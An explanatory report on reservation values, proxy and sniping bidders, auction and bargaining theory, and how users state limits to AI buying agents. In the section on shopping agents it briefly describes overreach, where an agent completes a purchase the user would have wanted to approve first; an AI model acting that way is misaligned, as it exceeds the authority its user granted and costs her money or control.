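# Reservation values and automated buyers: how people state their limits to bidding proxies and AI agents, and where it goes wrong

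## What a reservation value is and how a proxy uses it

A reservation value is the highest price a buyer would pay rather than walk away. Economists also call it a reservation price or maximum willingness to pay. A buyer who bids or haggles in person can keep the number to herself and may never work it out exactly. If she uses a proxy, now usually software that bids, negotiates or buys for her, she normally has to name a figure because the proxy needs a limit.

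Stamp collectors were sending such figures to auctioneers in New York in the 1870s. Online auction sites automated the practice in the 1990s under the name proxy bidding. People now also hand purchases to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can search shops, write to sellers and pay. The stamp collectors wrote down a price for each lot, but someone using a shopping agent may type a single sentence that doesn't mention a price.

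### One purchase and its several prices

Take a buyer, B, who has found a used coffee grinder in an online listing. Owning it would be worth $120 to her. A shop nearby sells a plainer grinder for $70, and that one would be worth $100 to her, so if she walks away from the listing she can still make a purchase that leaves her $30 better off. The listed grinder has to do at least as well, which it does at any total price up to $90. Her reservation value is therefore $90. In symbols,

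r = v − (v′ − p′),

where v is what the item is worth to her, and v′ and p′ are the worth and the price of her best alternative. If no alternative is worth its price, the bracket drops out and r = v.

Harvard Law School's *What is Reservation Price?* recommends the same sequence to negotiators: list the alternatives, value each one, pick the best, and derive the walk-away price from it. So if the shop cuts its price to $60, B's limit for the listed grinder falls to $80, even though that grinder has not changed.

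Shipping costs another $10. eBay's help page *Automatic bidding* says bidders have to allow for that themselves, so with the shop's price back at $70, the most B can sensibly bid is $80. Leaving shipping aside from here on, her limit is $80.

B's reservation value differs from several related numbers. Her budget of $150 for kitchen equipment this month is the money she has available, not what the grinder is worth to her. A budget can also be lower than the reservation value. If she had only $60 left, she would have to stop at $60 even though she was willing to pay more. Her target price, the price she hopes for, is $55. Air University's *Distributive Fights and Integrative Efforts Key Terms*, a negotiation glossary, uses the terms aspiration point and reservation point for the hoped-for price and the limit, and bargaining range for the distance between them. Similar used grinders have been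 selling for about $70, which B regards as the fair price. That market price would be her reservation value only if paying more would annoy her so much that she preferred the shop's grinder.

The seller also has a limit, the reserve price, which is the lowest price they will accept. In this example it is $40. The seller can publish it as the opening price or hide it. If an eBay seller hides it, bidders see only whether the bidding has met the reserve.

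The literature uses the term "reservation price" inconsistently. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels use it for whatever number a bidder submits to the auction site. In *Identification and estimation of a bidding model for electronic auctions*, Hickman, Hubbard and Paarsch (2017) at one point use it for the seller's minimum. The first usage is the bigger problem because it assumes that people submit the most they would really pay, and whether they do is an empirical question. This report therefore distinguishes the reservation value, or true limit, which is the most the user would actually pay, from the stated limit, which is the number the user gives the proxy.

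### Proxy bidding, step by step

The procedure is older than computers. Lucking-Reiley (2000), in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*, quotes the New York stamp dealer William P. Brown, who in 1878 invited out-of-town collectors to send in the highest price they would pay. If bids of 20 and 25 cents arrived for one lot, the auctioneer would open at 21 cents and sell to the 25-cent bidder at that price unless someone in the room bid higher. In that case, he would keep bidding for the absent collector up to 25 cents. By 1897 Brown was running a sale with no bidders in the room. In his example, a lot draws offers of $1.50, $1.60, $2 and $10, and the $10 bidder gets it for $2.10.

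eBay's software follows the same rule. The bidder enters a maximum, and the site bids for her in fixed steps, or increments, going only as high as it must to keep her in front. The increment grows with the price; between $25 and $99.99 it is $1. Suppose the grinder's seller opens the auction at $40 and three people enter maximums in turn.

| Event | Leader | Price shown | What onlookers can work out |
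|---|---|---|---|
| A enters $50 | A | $40 | A will pay at least $40 |
| B enters $80 | B | $51 | A stopped at $50; B will pay at least $51 |
| C enters $65 | B | $66 | C stopped at $65; B will pay at least $66 |
| The auction closes | B wins | $66 | Nothing further about B |

When B arrives, the software raises A's bid to its ceiling of $50 and puts B one increment above. C is outbid immediately because the software raises B's bid to $66. A and C can still bid higher, but if neither does, B pays $66. The other bidders and the seller can't see that she authorised another $14, though the auction site has it on file. The order of arrival doesn't affect the price, provided everyone enters one number and every bid above the current price gets through.

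Hickman and colleagues state the price rule exactly. With b₁ the highest bid, b₂ the second-highest and Δ the increment, the winner pays

p = min(b₁, b₂ + Δ).

In the example, that is the smaller of $80 and $66. Had C entered $79.50, adding a full increment would have brought the price to $80.50, more than B authorised, so B would have paid her limit of $80. In earlier work, Hickman found that the winner's own bid set the price nearly one time in four in a sample of eBay laptop auctions with an average price of roughly $300 and an increment of $5.

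### The second-price rule, and two kinds of value

Ignoring the increment, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Economists call this the second-price rule. B's number determines whether she wins but has almost no effect on what she pays. If she had entered $70 or $700, the price would still have been $66. Lucking-Reiley once entered $800 on eBay for used software and got it for $550. Under a first-price rule, where the winner pays her own bid, B would have paid the full $80 she entered, so she would have had good reason to bid less. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a bidder in a sealed second-price auction does best, under certain conditions, by entering exactly what the item is worth to her.

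One of those conditions concerns the kind of value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), distinguishes private values from common values. With a private value, each bidder knows what the object is worth to her and would learn nothing from the others' valuations. With a common value, the object is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. A grinder that B will use in her own kitchen is close to a private value. The Academy's example of a common value is a lease to drill for oil, where every company would extract the same oil but each has its own imperfect geological test. Most real auctions mix the two, since anything with a resale value has a common component.

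Common values make the limit itself harder to find. Suppose two dealers bid for an antique grinder that will resell for $80. One estimates $95 and the other $65. Their errors cancel on average, but the auction does not pick a dealer at random. It picks the one who guessed high. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two estimates and β is the true value, then for the first dealer

E[β | θ₁, θ₂ < θ₁] < θ₁,

that is, once she learns that her estimate was the higher one, she should expect the object to be worth less than she had thought. Economists call the resulting tendency to overpay the winner's curse. A careful dealer lowers her estimate before bidding, and auction theorists speak of "shading" when she does so. The word has a second use that matters more for proxies: a bidder shades when she deliberately states a limit below her true one. The dealer who corrects for the winner's curse is still working out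 what her true limit is.

In such an auction, a bidder can learn from other people's bids, so the bidder's reservation value may reasonably change during the auction, whereas it should not change if values are purely private.

### How the auction ends

Timing can still matter when people bid through a proxy, because some don't enter their maximum at the start as the proxy's design intends. Instead, they bid incrementally, entering a low bid and raising it each time someone outbids them. Suppose C would go as high as $75 but has entered just $55, enough to lead A. If B enters $80 with days to go, C keeps raising her bid until she reaches $75, and B pays $76. If B enters the same $80 in the last few seconds, C has no time to respond and B pays $56. Bidding in the last moments before a fixed deadline is called sniping.

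This depends on the deadline being fixed. When Roth and Ockenfels collected their data in 1999 and 2000, eBay auctions ended at a set time. Amazon then ran auctions under otherwise similar rules, but extended them until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On Amazon, C would have had ten minutes to respond, and B would have paid $76 whenever she bid. A fixed deadline also helps bidders keep others from using what they know. An antiques expert's bid suggests to everyone watching that the piece is probably genuine, and bidding in the last seconds leaves them too little time to respond.

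Late bidding also protects buyers against shill bidding, in which the seller or an accomplice enters fake bids to push up the price. A shill can drive the price close to B's $80 maximum by repeatedly bidding against her proxy, but only after she has entered that maximum.

### What the user hands over

Proxies differ in how much they leave to be decided, and the user's instructions are a good guide to that.

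The bidder built into an auction site takes one number and only applies a published rule to it. Like eBay, the US General Services Administration's vehicle auction site has such a bidder. A buyer there can enter either the next minimum bid or a larger maximum for the system to bid up to, as GSA's *Bidding* describes. The site promises to keep the maximum confidential, but it also runs the sale and typically earns more when the price is higher.

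A sniping service takes a maximum bid and a time from the user, waits until the last seconds of the auction, and then enters the maximum in full. The auction site's own proxy handles the bidding after that. New users often think the service raises their bid step by step, a mistake that Gixen's *How does ebay bidding work?* corrects. Another service, eSnipe, gives an example in *How much do you bid for me?* in which the leading bidder is shown at $20 but has a maximum of $22. The service enters its customer's $90 three seconds before the end, and the customer wins at $23. Sniping adds the risk that the bid never arrives. Roth and Ockenfels report that 4.5 percent of eSnipe's late bids failed to get through in September 2000.

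With a negotiating agent, the user provides a number and some instructions. B might tell the agent to start at $50, go no higher than $80, and ask for the spare parts. At auction, C's $65 set the price, and B's limit did not have to affect it. In a bargain with a single seller, any price between the seller's $40 and B's $80 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the outcome depends on what each side does and reveals. Harvard Law School calls the other party's reservation price the key to knowing how far one can push. A seller who learns of the $80 can refuse to take less. Leakage occurs when the other side learns the user's limit from what a proxy writes or does. An agent can leak the limit without stating the number, for instance by raising its offers in a pattern that points to $80.

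A shopping agent may get only a description, such as "find me a good used coffee grinder". It then has to ask for the user's limit (elicitation) or estimate it from the user's past orders, the wording of the request or other people's purchases (inference). Market data would lead it to estimate $70, the going rate, but B's limit is $80. Unlike an auction site's bidding proxy, the agent also chooses what to buy and perhaps when to pay. If it completes a purchase that B would have wanted to approve first, it has done more than she authorised. This is called overreach, and it can happen at a price well under her limit.

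### Where error can enter

Between what B would really pay and what her proxy does with the purchase, things can go wrong in three places.

She may not know her limit. To arrive at $90, she would have to know how much the grinder is worth to her, how much the shop's plainer model is worth to her, and what the plainer model actually sells for. Few people shopping for a grinder work these out. They may have a vague range in mind, or a figure that shifts with the last price they saw.

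A user may know her reservation value and still state a different number. Lucking-Reiley quotes a veteran stamp collector, Herbert Trenchard, who sent conservative bids to mail auctions because a very high one would alert the auctioneer to a lot's hidden worth. This is called shading, and it was a reasoned response to the auctioneer being able to see his bids. A user may also misstate her limit by accident, by entering her budget or target price in a box labeled "maximum" or by forgetting the shipping.

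A proxy may also ignore the limit, reveal it, or guess it wrongly when nobody supplied one. The auctioneer Jeff Purser told Lucking-Reiley that he had promised to reduce mail bids to one step above the next highest bid, but with a bank loan due, he charged an elderly customer the full amount of his bid on every lot. He recalculated the invoices after his wife objected, and left the business. Software that applies a fixed rule removes this temptation from the bidding itself, but whoever runs the software can still be tempted.

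These failures are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose B enters $60, loses the lead, and comes back with $80. She may not have known her limit until the loss made her think about it. She may have known it all along and held back. Or she may have learned something from the rival bid, in which case she made no error. The auction record shows the same two bids in every case. Checking that the proxy followed its instructions doesn't rule out a mistake either. A proxy told $100 by mistake can follow its instructions exactly and buy the grinder for $95, which is $15 more than B would knowingly have paid. To separate the explanations, a researcher needs to know the true limit independently of the bid. Researchers usually set the limit themselves, by paying participants in cash according to values that they learn before they bid.

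## Auction theory: when it is safe to tell a proxy your true maximum

eBay once advised its members to enter "the absolute maximum they are willing to pay" at the start of an auction and leave the rest to the site's proxy, as Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, report. The theory behind that advice is older than the site. In 1961 Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, looked for a way of taking sealed bids that would work out like an ordinary open auction, where the bidding stops at about the second-highest value. His answer was the second-price rule, and his argument for bidding one's true value under it is short.

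### Vickrey's argument

B's limit for the used grinder is $80, and she doesn't know what the highest rival bid will be. The table shows her gain (her limit minus the price she pays) for three bids she might enter, without counting the bid increment.

| Highest rival bid | B enters $60 | B enters $80 | B enters $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| $70 | 0 | $10 | $10 |
| $90 | 0 | 0 | −$10 |
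| $110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entering $60 instead of her $80 limit changes B's result only if the highest rival bid falls between the two, and then she misses a purchase she would have wanted. Entering $100 changes it only if the highest rival bid falls between $80 and $100, and then she overpays. Otherwise, all three bids do equally well. In general, if her limit is r, her bid is b and the highest rival bid is h, she forgoes a gain of r − h when b < h < r and overpays by h − r when r < h < b. Bidding r is what economists call a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. B therefore doesn't have to guess their bids or assume that they are sensible.

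If the winner paid her own bid, she would have to guess how far below her value to bid. Vickrey worked out the best bids for that case when N bidders draw their values evenly from one range starting at zero. Each should bid (N − 1)/N of her value, which is half with two bidders and four fifths with five. To use that formula, a bidder needs to know how many rivals she has and what they are likely to think the item is worth. Under Vickrey's rule she doesn't need to know either, which he counted among its main advantages. This also makes the rule suit a proxy, because the bidder only has to tell it her maximum.

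The argument takes several things for granted:

- B knows her limit, and nothing in the other bids would change it.
- Her limit already allows for whatever else she could buy, now or later.
- Each bidder bids once, without seeing the other bids, and every bid arrives.
- The winner pays exactly the second-highest bid.
- The bidders make no side deals.
- The auctioneer follows the rule, and nobody uses the bids against the bidders afterwards.

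Some of these assumptions hardly matter to B. Side deals mostly hurt the seller. If C takes money to stay out, B should still enter $80. The bid increment matters little because the most B could save by bidding around it is one increment. If she knew that C's last-second bid was $65, she could enter $65.01 and pay that, instead of entering $80 and paying $66. Ockenfels and Roth point out that because of this, bidding your true maximum on eBay is not strictly dominant even when everyone bids at the last instant.

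### Rivals who have time to answer

Suppose the bidder's limit is now $100. Her only rival would go to $90 but has entered just $20, and he raises his bid each time someone passes it. With a $1 increment, if she bids $100 early, she wins at $91, because he keeps responding until he reaches his limit. If she bids $100 in the last few seconds, too late for him to respond, she wins at $21. She gains $9 by bidding early and $79 by sniping. She states her true maximum both times, so the $70 difference comes entirely from timing.

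A late bid may not get through. In a survey by Roth and Ockenfels, 63 of 73 late bidders said that at least once they had started to make a bid but the auction closed before they could finish. If p is the chance that the bid gets through, sniping is worth 79p dollars on average, which is more than the certain $9 as long as p is above about 11 percent. At the failure rate that eSnipe had in September 2000, sniping would be worth about $75.

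The answer depends on the rival, though. If he would stop at $22, an early bid wins at $23 and gains her $77, slightly more than sniping would. If he had entered his full $90 at the start, the price would be $91 whenever she bid, so waiting would only add risk. If he would go to $110, she can't win by bidding early and should snipe no matter how poor her connection is.

She seldom knows which of these rivals she faces. Ockenfels and Roth prove, using just two of them, that eBay bidders have no dominant strategy, meaning one that is best against every rival. One rival enters the minimum and answers any challenge with an unbeatable bid, so she can win only by bidding when he can no longer reply. The other never bids, so waiting risks losing an item she could have had for certain at the minimum price.

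### Sniping among bidders who all know better

Ockenfels and Roth show that sniping can persist even after everyone has learned to enter a full maximum. In their example, two bidders value an item equally. Suppose that value is $100, the minimum bid is $1, and a last-moment bid has a 0.8 chance of arriving. Each bidder plans to bid $100 at the last moment, or at once if the other bids early.

If one of them does move early, the other answers, the price goes to $100 and neither gains anything. If both wait, there are three kinds of outcome. Both bids arrive with probability 0.64, and the price is again $100. Both fail with probability 0.04, and the item goes unsold. In the remaining cases only one bid arrives, and that bidder pays $1. Each bidder's chance of being the lucky one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so waiting is worth

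0.16 × $99 = $15.84

to each of them. Neither can do better by bidding early, which makes the pair of plans an equilibrium. The seller pays for it. Average revenue is 0.64 × $100 + 0.32 × $1 = $64.32, against $100 if both had bid early.

This works like collusion, although the two bidders never communicate, and it depends on some late bids failing to arrive. The gain is p(1 − p)(H − m), where p is the probability that a late bid arrives, H is the shared value and m is the minimum bid. It shrinks to about $4.25 at a 95.5 percent arrival rate and disappears with perfect transmission. Sniping an incremental bidder, by contrast, becomes more profitable as transmission improves, so it is the more durable motive on a modern connection. Ockenfels and Roth claim only that an equilibrium with late bidding can exist. Both bidders entering $100 early is also an equilibrium, and when bidders' values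 differ, the result depends on how they differ, on p and on the number of bidders.

Amazon's automatic extension removed both motives for bidding late. An incremental rival always had ten more minutes to respond, so a late bid was still risky but no longer had an advantage. In the two-bidder example, suppose one late bid arrives and the other fails. On eBay, the auction ends at $1. On Amazon, the successful bid extends the auction, and the other bidder then enters $100, which eliminates the gain.

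The two bidders cannot keep waiting through extensions forever, because every extension requires a higher bid and neither will pay more than $100. In the last possible round, both bid up to $100 while their bids are still sure to arrive, so neither gains anything. A late bid in the round before would lead only to that last round, so there is no reason to wait then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The proof needs one small assumption, that a bidder who will gain nothing either way would rather win than lose. In line with this argument, Ockenfels and Roth found far more late bidding on eBay than on Amazon.

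### Another one next week

Unlike someone who loses a unique Renoir, a bidder who loses an eBay auction can often bid on a similar item within days. The marketing scholar Robert Zeithammer makes this comparison in Chicago Booth's *Strategic Bidding on eBay* and concludes that bidders should consider all the auctions they know about.

Suppose an item is worth $100 to a bidder, and she expects an average gain of $15 from the next auction if she loses today. Winning today at $90 leaves her $10 better off, which is less than she could expect by losing. Her break-even price is $100 − $15 = $85, so she should enter $85.

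Vickrey had already solved a case of this kind, in which two identical items are sold one after the other, each bidder wants only one, and values are again spread evenly from zero. With N bidders, the best bid for the first item is (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the bidder's value. With five bidders, someone who values the item at $100 should stop at $75 in the first auction and go to $100 in the second.

Auction theorists call this shading too, but the bidder who enters $85 is stating her true reservation value for today. B's limit for the grinder was likewise lower than the $120 it was worth to her, because she could fall back on the shop's model. Under Vickrey's rule, the $85 bidder should still enter her true limit, and it would be a mistake to enter $100 because the item is worth that much to her.

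### Bidders who have not worked out their limit

Rasmusen's *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty over One's Own Private Value in Auctions* (2006) begins with a story he heard from a colleague and embellished. Jeff has entered a maximum of $2,100 for a custom-made amplifier, and the next bidder is at $1,400. In the last five minutes the price climbs to $2,150. Jeff now thinks hard about what the amplifier is worth to him and realizes he would have paid $2,500, but the auction closes before he can bid again.

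On the usual view, Jeff made an error at the start. Rasmusen replies that working out one's own value takes time and sometimes money, and that it is reasonable to spend neither until the answer might matter. For example, an old table might be worth $140 to a bidder if it suits her room and $60 if it doesn't, with even odds, and finding out would take $10 worth of effort. Suppose the price has reached $70 and her only rival is about to drop out. If she buys without checking, she gains $30 on average. If she checks first, she has an even chance of a $70 gain and otherwise walks away, which averages $35, or $25 after the effort. So at $70 she should buy without checking. At $80 the two plans are equally good, and above $80 checking is better.

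Her best plan, if she has time to react, is to enter $80, which is below her average estimate of $100, and to investigate only if the price reaches that amount. She then either drops out or raises her maximum to $140. Anyone reading the bid history would see her nearly double her supposed maximum and might wrongly conclude that she had shaded her bid at first or got carried away later.

With a fixed deadline, a rival who knows his own value can exploit this. If nothing prompts her to investigate, she ends by entering her average estimate of $100. A rival with a limit of $130 can then snipe and win at $100, gaining $30. If he instead pushed the price to $80 early, she would check. Half the time she would find that the table suited her and outbid him, and half the time he would win at $80, so his average gain would be $25. He therefore does better by sniping. A rival with a limit of $110 would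 gain only $10 by sniping but an average of $15 by provoking her to check, so he bids early. With these numbers, and if her plan stays the same, the two strategies are equally good for a rival with a limit of $120.

Automatically extending the auction protects a bidder who is unsure of her own value, provided the extension lasts longer than she needs to decide. Without an extension, Rasmusen's advice depends on the cost of learning that value. If the cost is low, she should learn it before the auction. If it is very high, she should never learn it and should enter her average estimate. Waiting to see whether she needs to learn it is worthwhile only when the cost is in between, and waiting exposes her to sniping.

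### When other people's bids carry news

The table's value to her didn't depend on what the rival thought of it. When an item has a common value, rivals' bids are evidence about the item. Ockenfels and Roth model an antiques auction with a collector, who can't tell a genuine piece from a fake, and a dealer, who can. Suppose a fake is worth nothing to either of them, a genuine piece is worth $100 to the collector and $80 to the dealer, and the minimum bid is $10.

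An early bid from the dealer would show the collector that a piece is genuine, so he waits until she has no time to outbid him. She could enter $100 without waiting for his bid, but if nine pieces in ten are fakes, then nine times in ten she pays $10 for a fake. The tenth time, she gains $20 if the dealer's late bid arrives and $90 if it fails. With a 0.8 chance of arrival, she loses $5.60 per auction on average, so she stays out and the dealer usually gets the genuine pieces for $10. Automatic extension gives her time to respond to any bid he makes, so he never wins a genuine piece. This is good for the collector, but the dealer earns nothing from his expertise.

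The collector can't give a proxy a single maximum that is right in every case, because her limit is $100 if an expert wants the piece and no more than $10 if she sees no sign of expert interest. An open ascending auction lets bidders adjust as they watch one another, and Scientific American's *How Honesty Won This Economist a Nobel Prize* gives this as a reason the format is popular for selling art. A bidder who enters a maximum in advance loses that advantage unless she comes back and changes it.

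### An auctioneer who can see the bid

Vickrey knew that his rule made bidders depend on the seller's honesty. He proposed showing the winner the second-highest bid, and having a "trustworthy holder" collect and certify all the bids before the seller saw any of them, so that the seller couldn't add a false bid just below the highest. He also worried that the winner and a corrupt selling agent might pay off the runner-up and set the price at the third-highest bid.

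Almost thirty years later, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn observed in *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?* (1990) that hardly anyone used the method, although Lucking-Reiley later documented its use by stamp dealers. They blamed fear of cheating and, even more, bidders' reasons for not revealing their true values. For example, a bidder who enters $80 and pays $66 has told the auctioneer her maximum, which he can still use after the sale. If he also sells grinders directly, or sets the opening price the next time she bids, her honesty can cost her money even though he charged her correctly.

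*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in ways that each bidder could explain innocently. The auctioneer is assumed to deal with each bidder separately, as if by telephone. A bidder who enters $100 and is billed $99, for example, can't object, because someone else might have bid $99.

They then compared auctions that maximize the seller's expected revenue, assuming that bidders' private values are drawn independently from the same distribution and that only the winner pays. None of these auctions had all three properties in this table.

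| Format | One sealed bid is enough | Bidding one's true value is always best | Auctioneer gains nothing by hidden cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

The first-price auction passes the last test because the winner knows her own bid and so knows what she should pay. The ascending auction passes because the auctioneer doesn't know the last bidder's limit, so he risks losing the sale if he invents rival bids. Suppose bidders' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100, the item is worth nothing to the seller, and all bidders but one have quit at $66. The auctioneer could invent bids to push the price to $75, but the remaining bidder's value could be anywhere between $66 and $100, so there is a 9 in 34 chance that she quits and he sells nothing. On average he would get about $55, which is less than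 the $66 he would get by selling to her now. In a second-price auction, he would know her bid and could charge up to that amount without any risk.

An eBay user who enters a maximum gives the site the same information as she would in a sealed-bid auction, even though the bidding looks like an ascending auction. A bidder who raises her bid by hand, in steps, never gives the site that number. This is a legitimate reason to bid incrementally, although it makes her easy to outbid in the final seconds. The public bid history also helps discourage a site from inventing bids, since a fake bid has to appear there under some account.

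Bidding software can't rely on such a history everywhere. In online advertising, programs bid for space in milliseconds. Akbarpour and Li quote a trade newsletter's 2017 report that some auctioneers there raised the minimum price after the bids had come in. Buyers couldn't tell, because neither they nor the publishers saw all the data.

In *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions*, Dianat and Freer (2021) tested how people behave when the seller can cheat. Two buyers received private values between 0 and 100 tokens and bid for an item. In one version, a computer charged the winner the lower bid. In another, a participant playing the seller saw both bids and could charge the winner anything up to the winning bid, which the buyers knew. If every seller charged the maximum, this version would be equivalent to a first-price auction, and buyers should bid half their value.

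Only three of the 48 sellers never overcharged in ten rounds, and 23 always did. On average, sellers took about 60 percent of the gap between the two bids. Buyers lowered their bids to about 0.83 of value, compared with 1.01 when the computer applied the rule and 0.74 in a true first-price auction. This gave them some protection but probably too little, since a risk-neutral buyer who expected to lose 60 percent of the gap should have bid about 0.63 of her value. Average revenue rose from 36 tokens to 53. When Dianat and Freer left the second-price rule out of the instructions and described only what the seller could do, sellers took more and bids fell to 0.75, so the stated rule had restrained people even though nothing enforced it. The experiment matched buyers and sellers anonymously in each round, and sellers might behave better in a marketplace where they have reputations to lose.

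Later work has revised the three-way choice. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, consider a seller with private information about her own costs. Even the optimal first-price auction is then no longer credible, because she can adjust the reserve price in response to bids she has seen while each bidder still believes he is in an ordinary sealed auction. The open ascending auction remains credible. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) recounts how Ferreira and Weinberg used cryptography to design an auction that is truthful, credible and optimal for the seller under certain conditions on the values. It delays the disclosure of bids and runs over a secure blockchain. Chitra and colleagues showed that any public broadcast channel can replace the blockchain.

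### What an AI buyer changes

When a buyer gives eBay's proxy her maximum, she also gives it to the auction site. If she has her own AI agent, she can tell only the agent. Suppose she tells it $80. In an ascending auction, the agent can answer each new price with "stay" or "quit", so the auctioneer is never given her maximum. People have always been able to bid this way themselves, but they had to be present. An agent removes that requirement, which makes it easier to use the ascending auction, the one standard format that is both truthful and credible.

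On a site with a fixed deadline, the same caution makes the agent an incremental bidder and an easy target for snipers. It can instead snipe by entering the full $80 in the last seconds, which gives rivals no time to answer, but then the site has the number before it settles the price. Which risk the agent should take depends on whether the user has more to fear from her rivals or from the auctioneer. A late bid could also fail to arrive, as eSnipe's sometimes did.

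An agent could do better than most people at allowing for later auctions, since it can follow every listing and estimate what waiting is worth. But it has to know whether the user's number already allows for them. If she says $100 because that is what the item is worth to her, the agent should subtract the $15 value of waiting and bid up to $85. If she has already subtracted it and says $85, an agent that subtracts it again will stop at $70 and lose auctions she wanted to win.

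An agent can make it easier for a bidder who hasn't worked out her limit to find facts, such as whether the table will fit through the door, but she still has to decide whether she will like it in the room. The agent can ask her when the price nears the point where the answer matters, which helps only if she replies before the deadline. Bidders need to give a different kind of instruction for items with common values. The collector's agent may correctly infer from a known dealer's bid that the item is worth more than she thought, but it can't act on that with a fixed cap of $10. The collector would have to give the agent a rule for changing the limit, and the agent would then need to judge whether the dealer's bid was real or a shill's.

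Using an agent does not make the auctioneer more honest. It also reveals the user's true maximum to the agent and whoever operates it. Vickrey's argument does not cover whether they will use that number only on the user's behalf.

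## Bargaining theory: why a user might misstate the limit to their own agent

When B haggles with a single seller who would accept $40, no rival bid sets the price, so stating her $80 limit can raise what she pays.

### Splitting the difference

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyzes a simple version of this problem. The buyer and the seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise there is no deal and no second round. Each side knows its own limit and, in the standard example, thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

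In equilibrium, a buyer with limit v offers 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with limit s asks 2s/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a limit of 0.9 therefore offers about 0.68.

The buyer's formula comes from weighing two effects. If sellers follow their formula, their asking prices are spread evenly upward from 1/4. When the buyer raises her offer b slightly, she gains some deals with sellers who were asking just above b, and each is worth v − b to her. But she also pays half of the increase in every deal she would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to b − 1/4. At her best offer the two effects cancel:

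v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

If limits range from $0 to $100, a buyer whose limit is $90 offers $68.33. She reaches a deal with 65 percent of sellers and gains $21.13 on average, counting failed deals as zero. If she offered her full $90, she would reach a deal with 97.5 percent of sellers but gain only $15.84 on average.

Because both sides shade, they trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, or $25. A seller with a limit of $70 asks for $71.67, which is more than the $90 buyer offers, so they miss a deal that would have gained them $20 in total. Only nine in sixteen of the pairs that could gain from trading do so. The missed deals are those with the least to gain, so buyers and sellers together still get about 84 percent of the possible benefit.

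### What no pair of agents can do

Other bargaining rules don't solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in this example no equilibrium of any voluntary bargaining game produces a larger total gain than the one above. Their general theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit, when the limits are independent and could lie anywhere in continuous, overlapping ranges. No procedure can then guarantee a deal whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, unless someone is forced to take part at an expected loss or an outsider puts in money.

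Suppose a broker asks both sides for their limits, charges the buyer the seller's limit and pays the seller the buyer's. Neither side's report affects its own price, so both can safely tell the truth, as under Vickrey's rule. With limits of $80 and $40, the broker collects $40 from the buyer and pays the seller $80, leaving a $40 loss for an outsider to cover. In the $0 to $100 example, the loss averages $16.67 per pair, as much as the buyer and seller together gain from trading. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would work.

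The theorem applies to AI agents because two users briefing their agents and letting them haggle is also a bargaining procedure. It still holds with more capable models and more rounds of messages, as long as the users choose what to tell their agents and are free to walk away.

The theorem doesn't cover every case. If the seller's limit can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that the result also depends on an assumption about how people value money, and that fully efficient trade is possible if risk aversion or the effect of wealth on preferences is large enough. That seems more likely to matter for a house than for a coffee grinder. The theorem is also about incentives, so it doesn't rule out efficient trade between two people who tell the truth even when lying would get them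 a better price.

### Misleading the seller and misleading the agent

The $90 buyer has a good reason to keep her limit from the seller. Whether she should also keep it from her own agent depends on what the agent does with it. An agent might submit the limit itself, as a sniping service does, or work out the best offer for someone with that limit. The table gives her average gain in the split-the-difference game.

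| | Agent submits the number as given | Agent shades for her |
|---|---|---|
| She states $90 | $15.84 | $21.13 |
| She states $68.33 | $21.13 | $18.78 |

If her agent submits the number as given, she has to shade it herself. If the agent does the shading, she should tell it her true limit, because otherwise it shades a number she has already shaded. It would then offer $53.89 and reach a deal with only 43 percent of sellers instead of 65 percent. Its deals would be cheaper, averaging $46.67 instead of $57.50, but not by enough to make up for the ones it lost.

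The right-hand column illustrates the revelation principle. In any game where people do best by shading, an intermediary could instead ask for their true limits and make the offers they would have made. Nobody would gain by lying to the intermediary. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that anyone who gained that way would also have gained in the original game by bargaining as if her limit were different.

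Suppose the user doesn't know which kind of agent she has. In this example, being honest with an agent that submits her number costs her $5.28, and lying to an agent that shades costs her $2.35. She should tell the truth only if she thinks the chance that her agent shades is above about 69 percent.

### Limits the seller can see

All this assumes that the seller doesn't know what the buyer told her agent. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, considered what happens if he does. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. Her agent's board of directors has authorized at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, and the seller knows that too. He can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer does better because her agent can't pay what the house is worth to her, an arrangement economists call strategic delegation.

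The restriction works only if the seller can see it and believes it is permanent. Otherwise, Schelling says, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. And if the seller has already bound himself to $19,000 in the same way, there is no sale.

Most shopping agents would fail Schelling's test, because a seller can't normally inspect an agent's instructions and the user can change them from her phone. If the agent writes that it can't go above $16,000, the seller can tell it to ask the user for a higher limit. For the limit to bind, a marketplace would have to certify it to the seller and stop the user from raising it before a deadline.

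Even then, the buyer might have a reason to mislead her agent instead of giving it an order. Suppose the agent has some discretion and acts in her interest as far as it can tell. If she tells it that the house is worth $20,000 to her, it should raise its offer at the last moment rather than lose the house, and a seller who expects this will wait. If she tells it that the house is worth only $16,000 to her, it has no reason to offer more than that.

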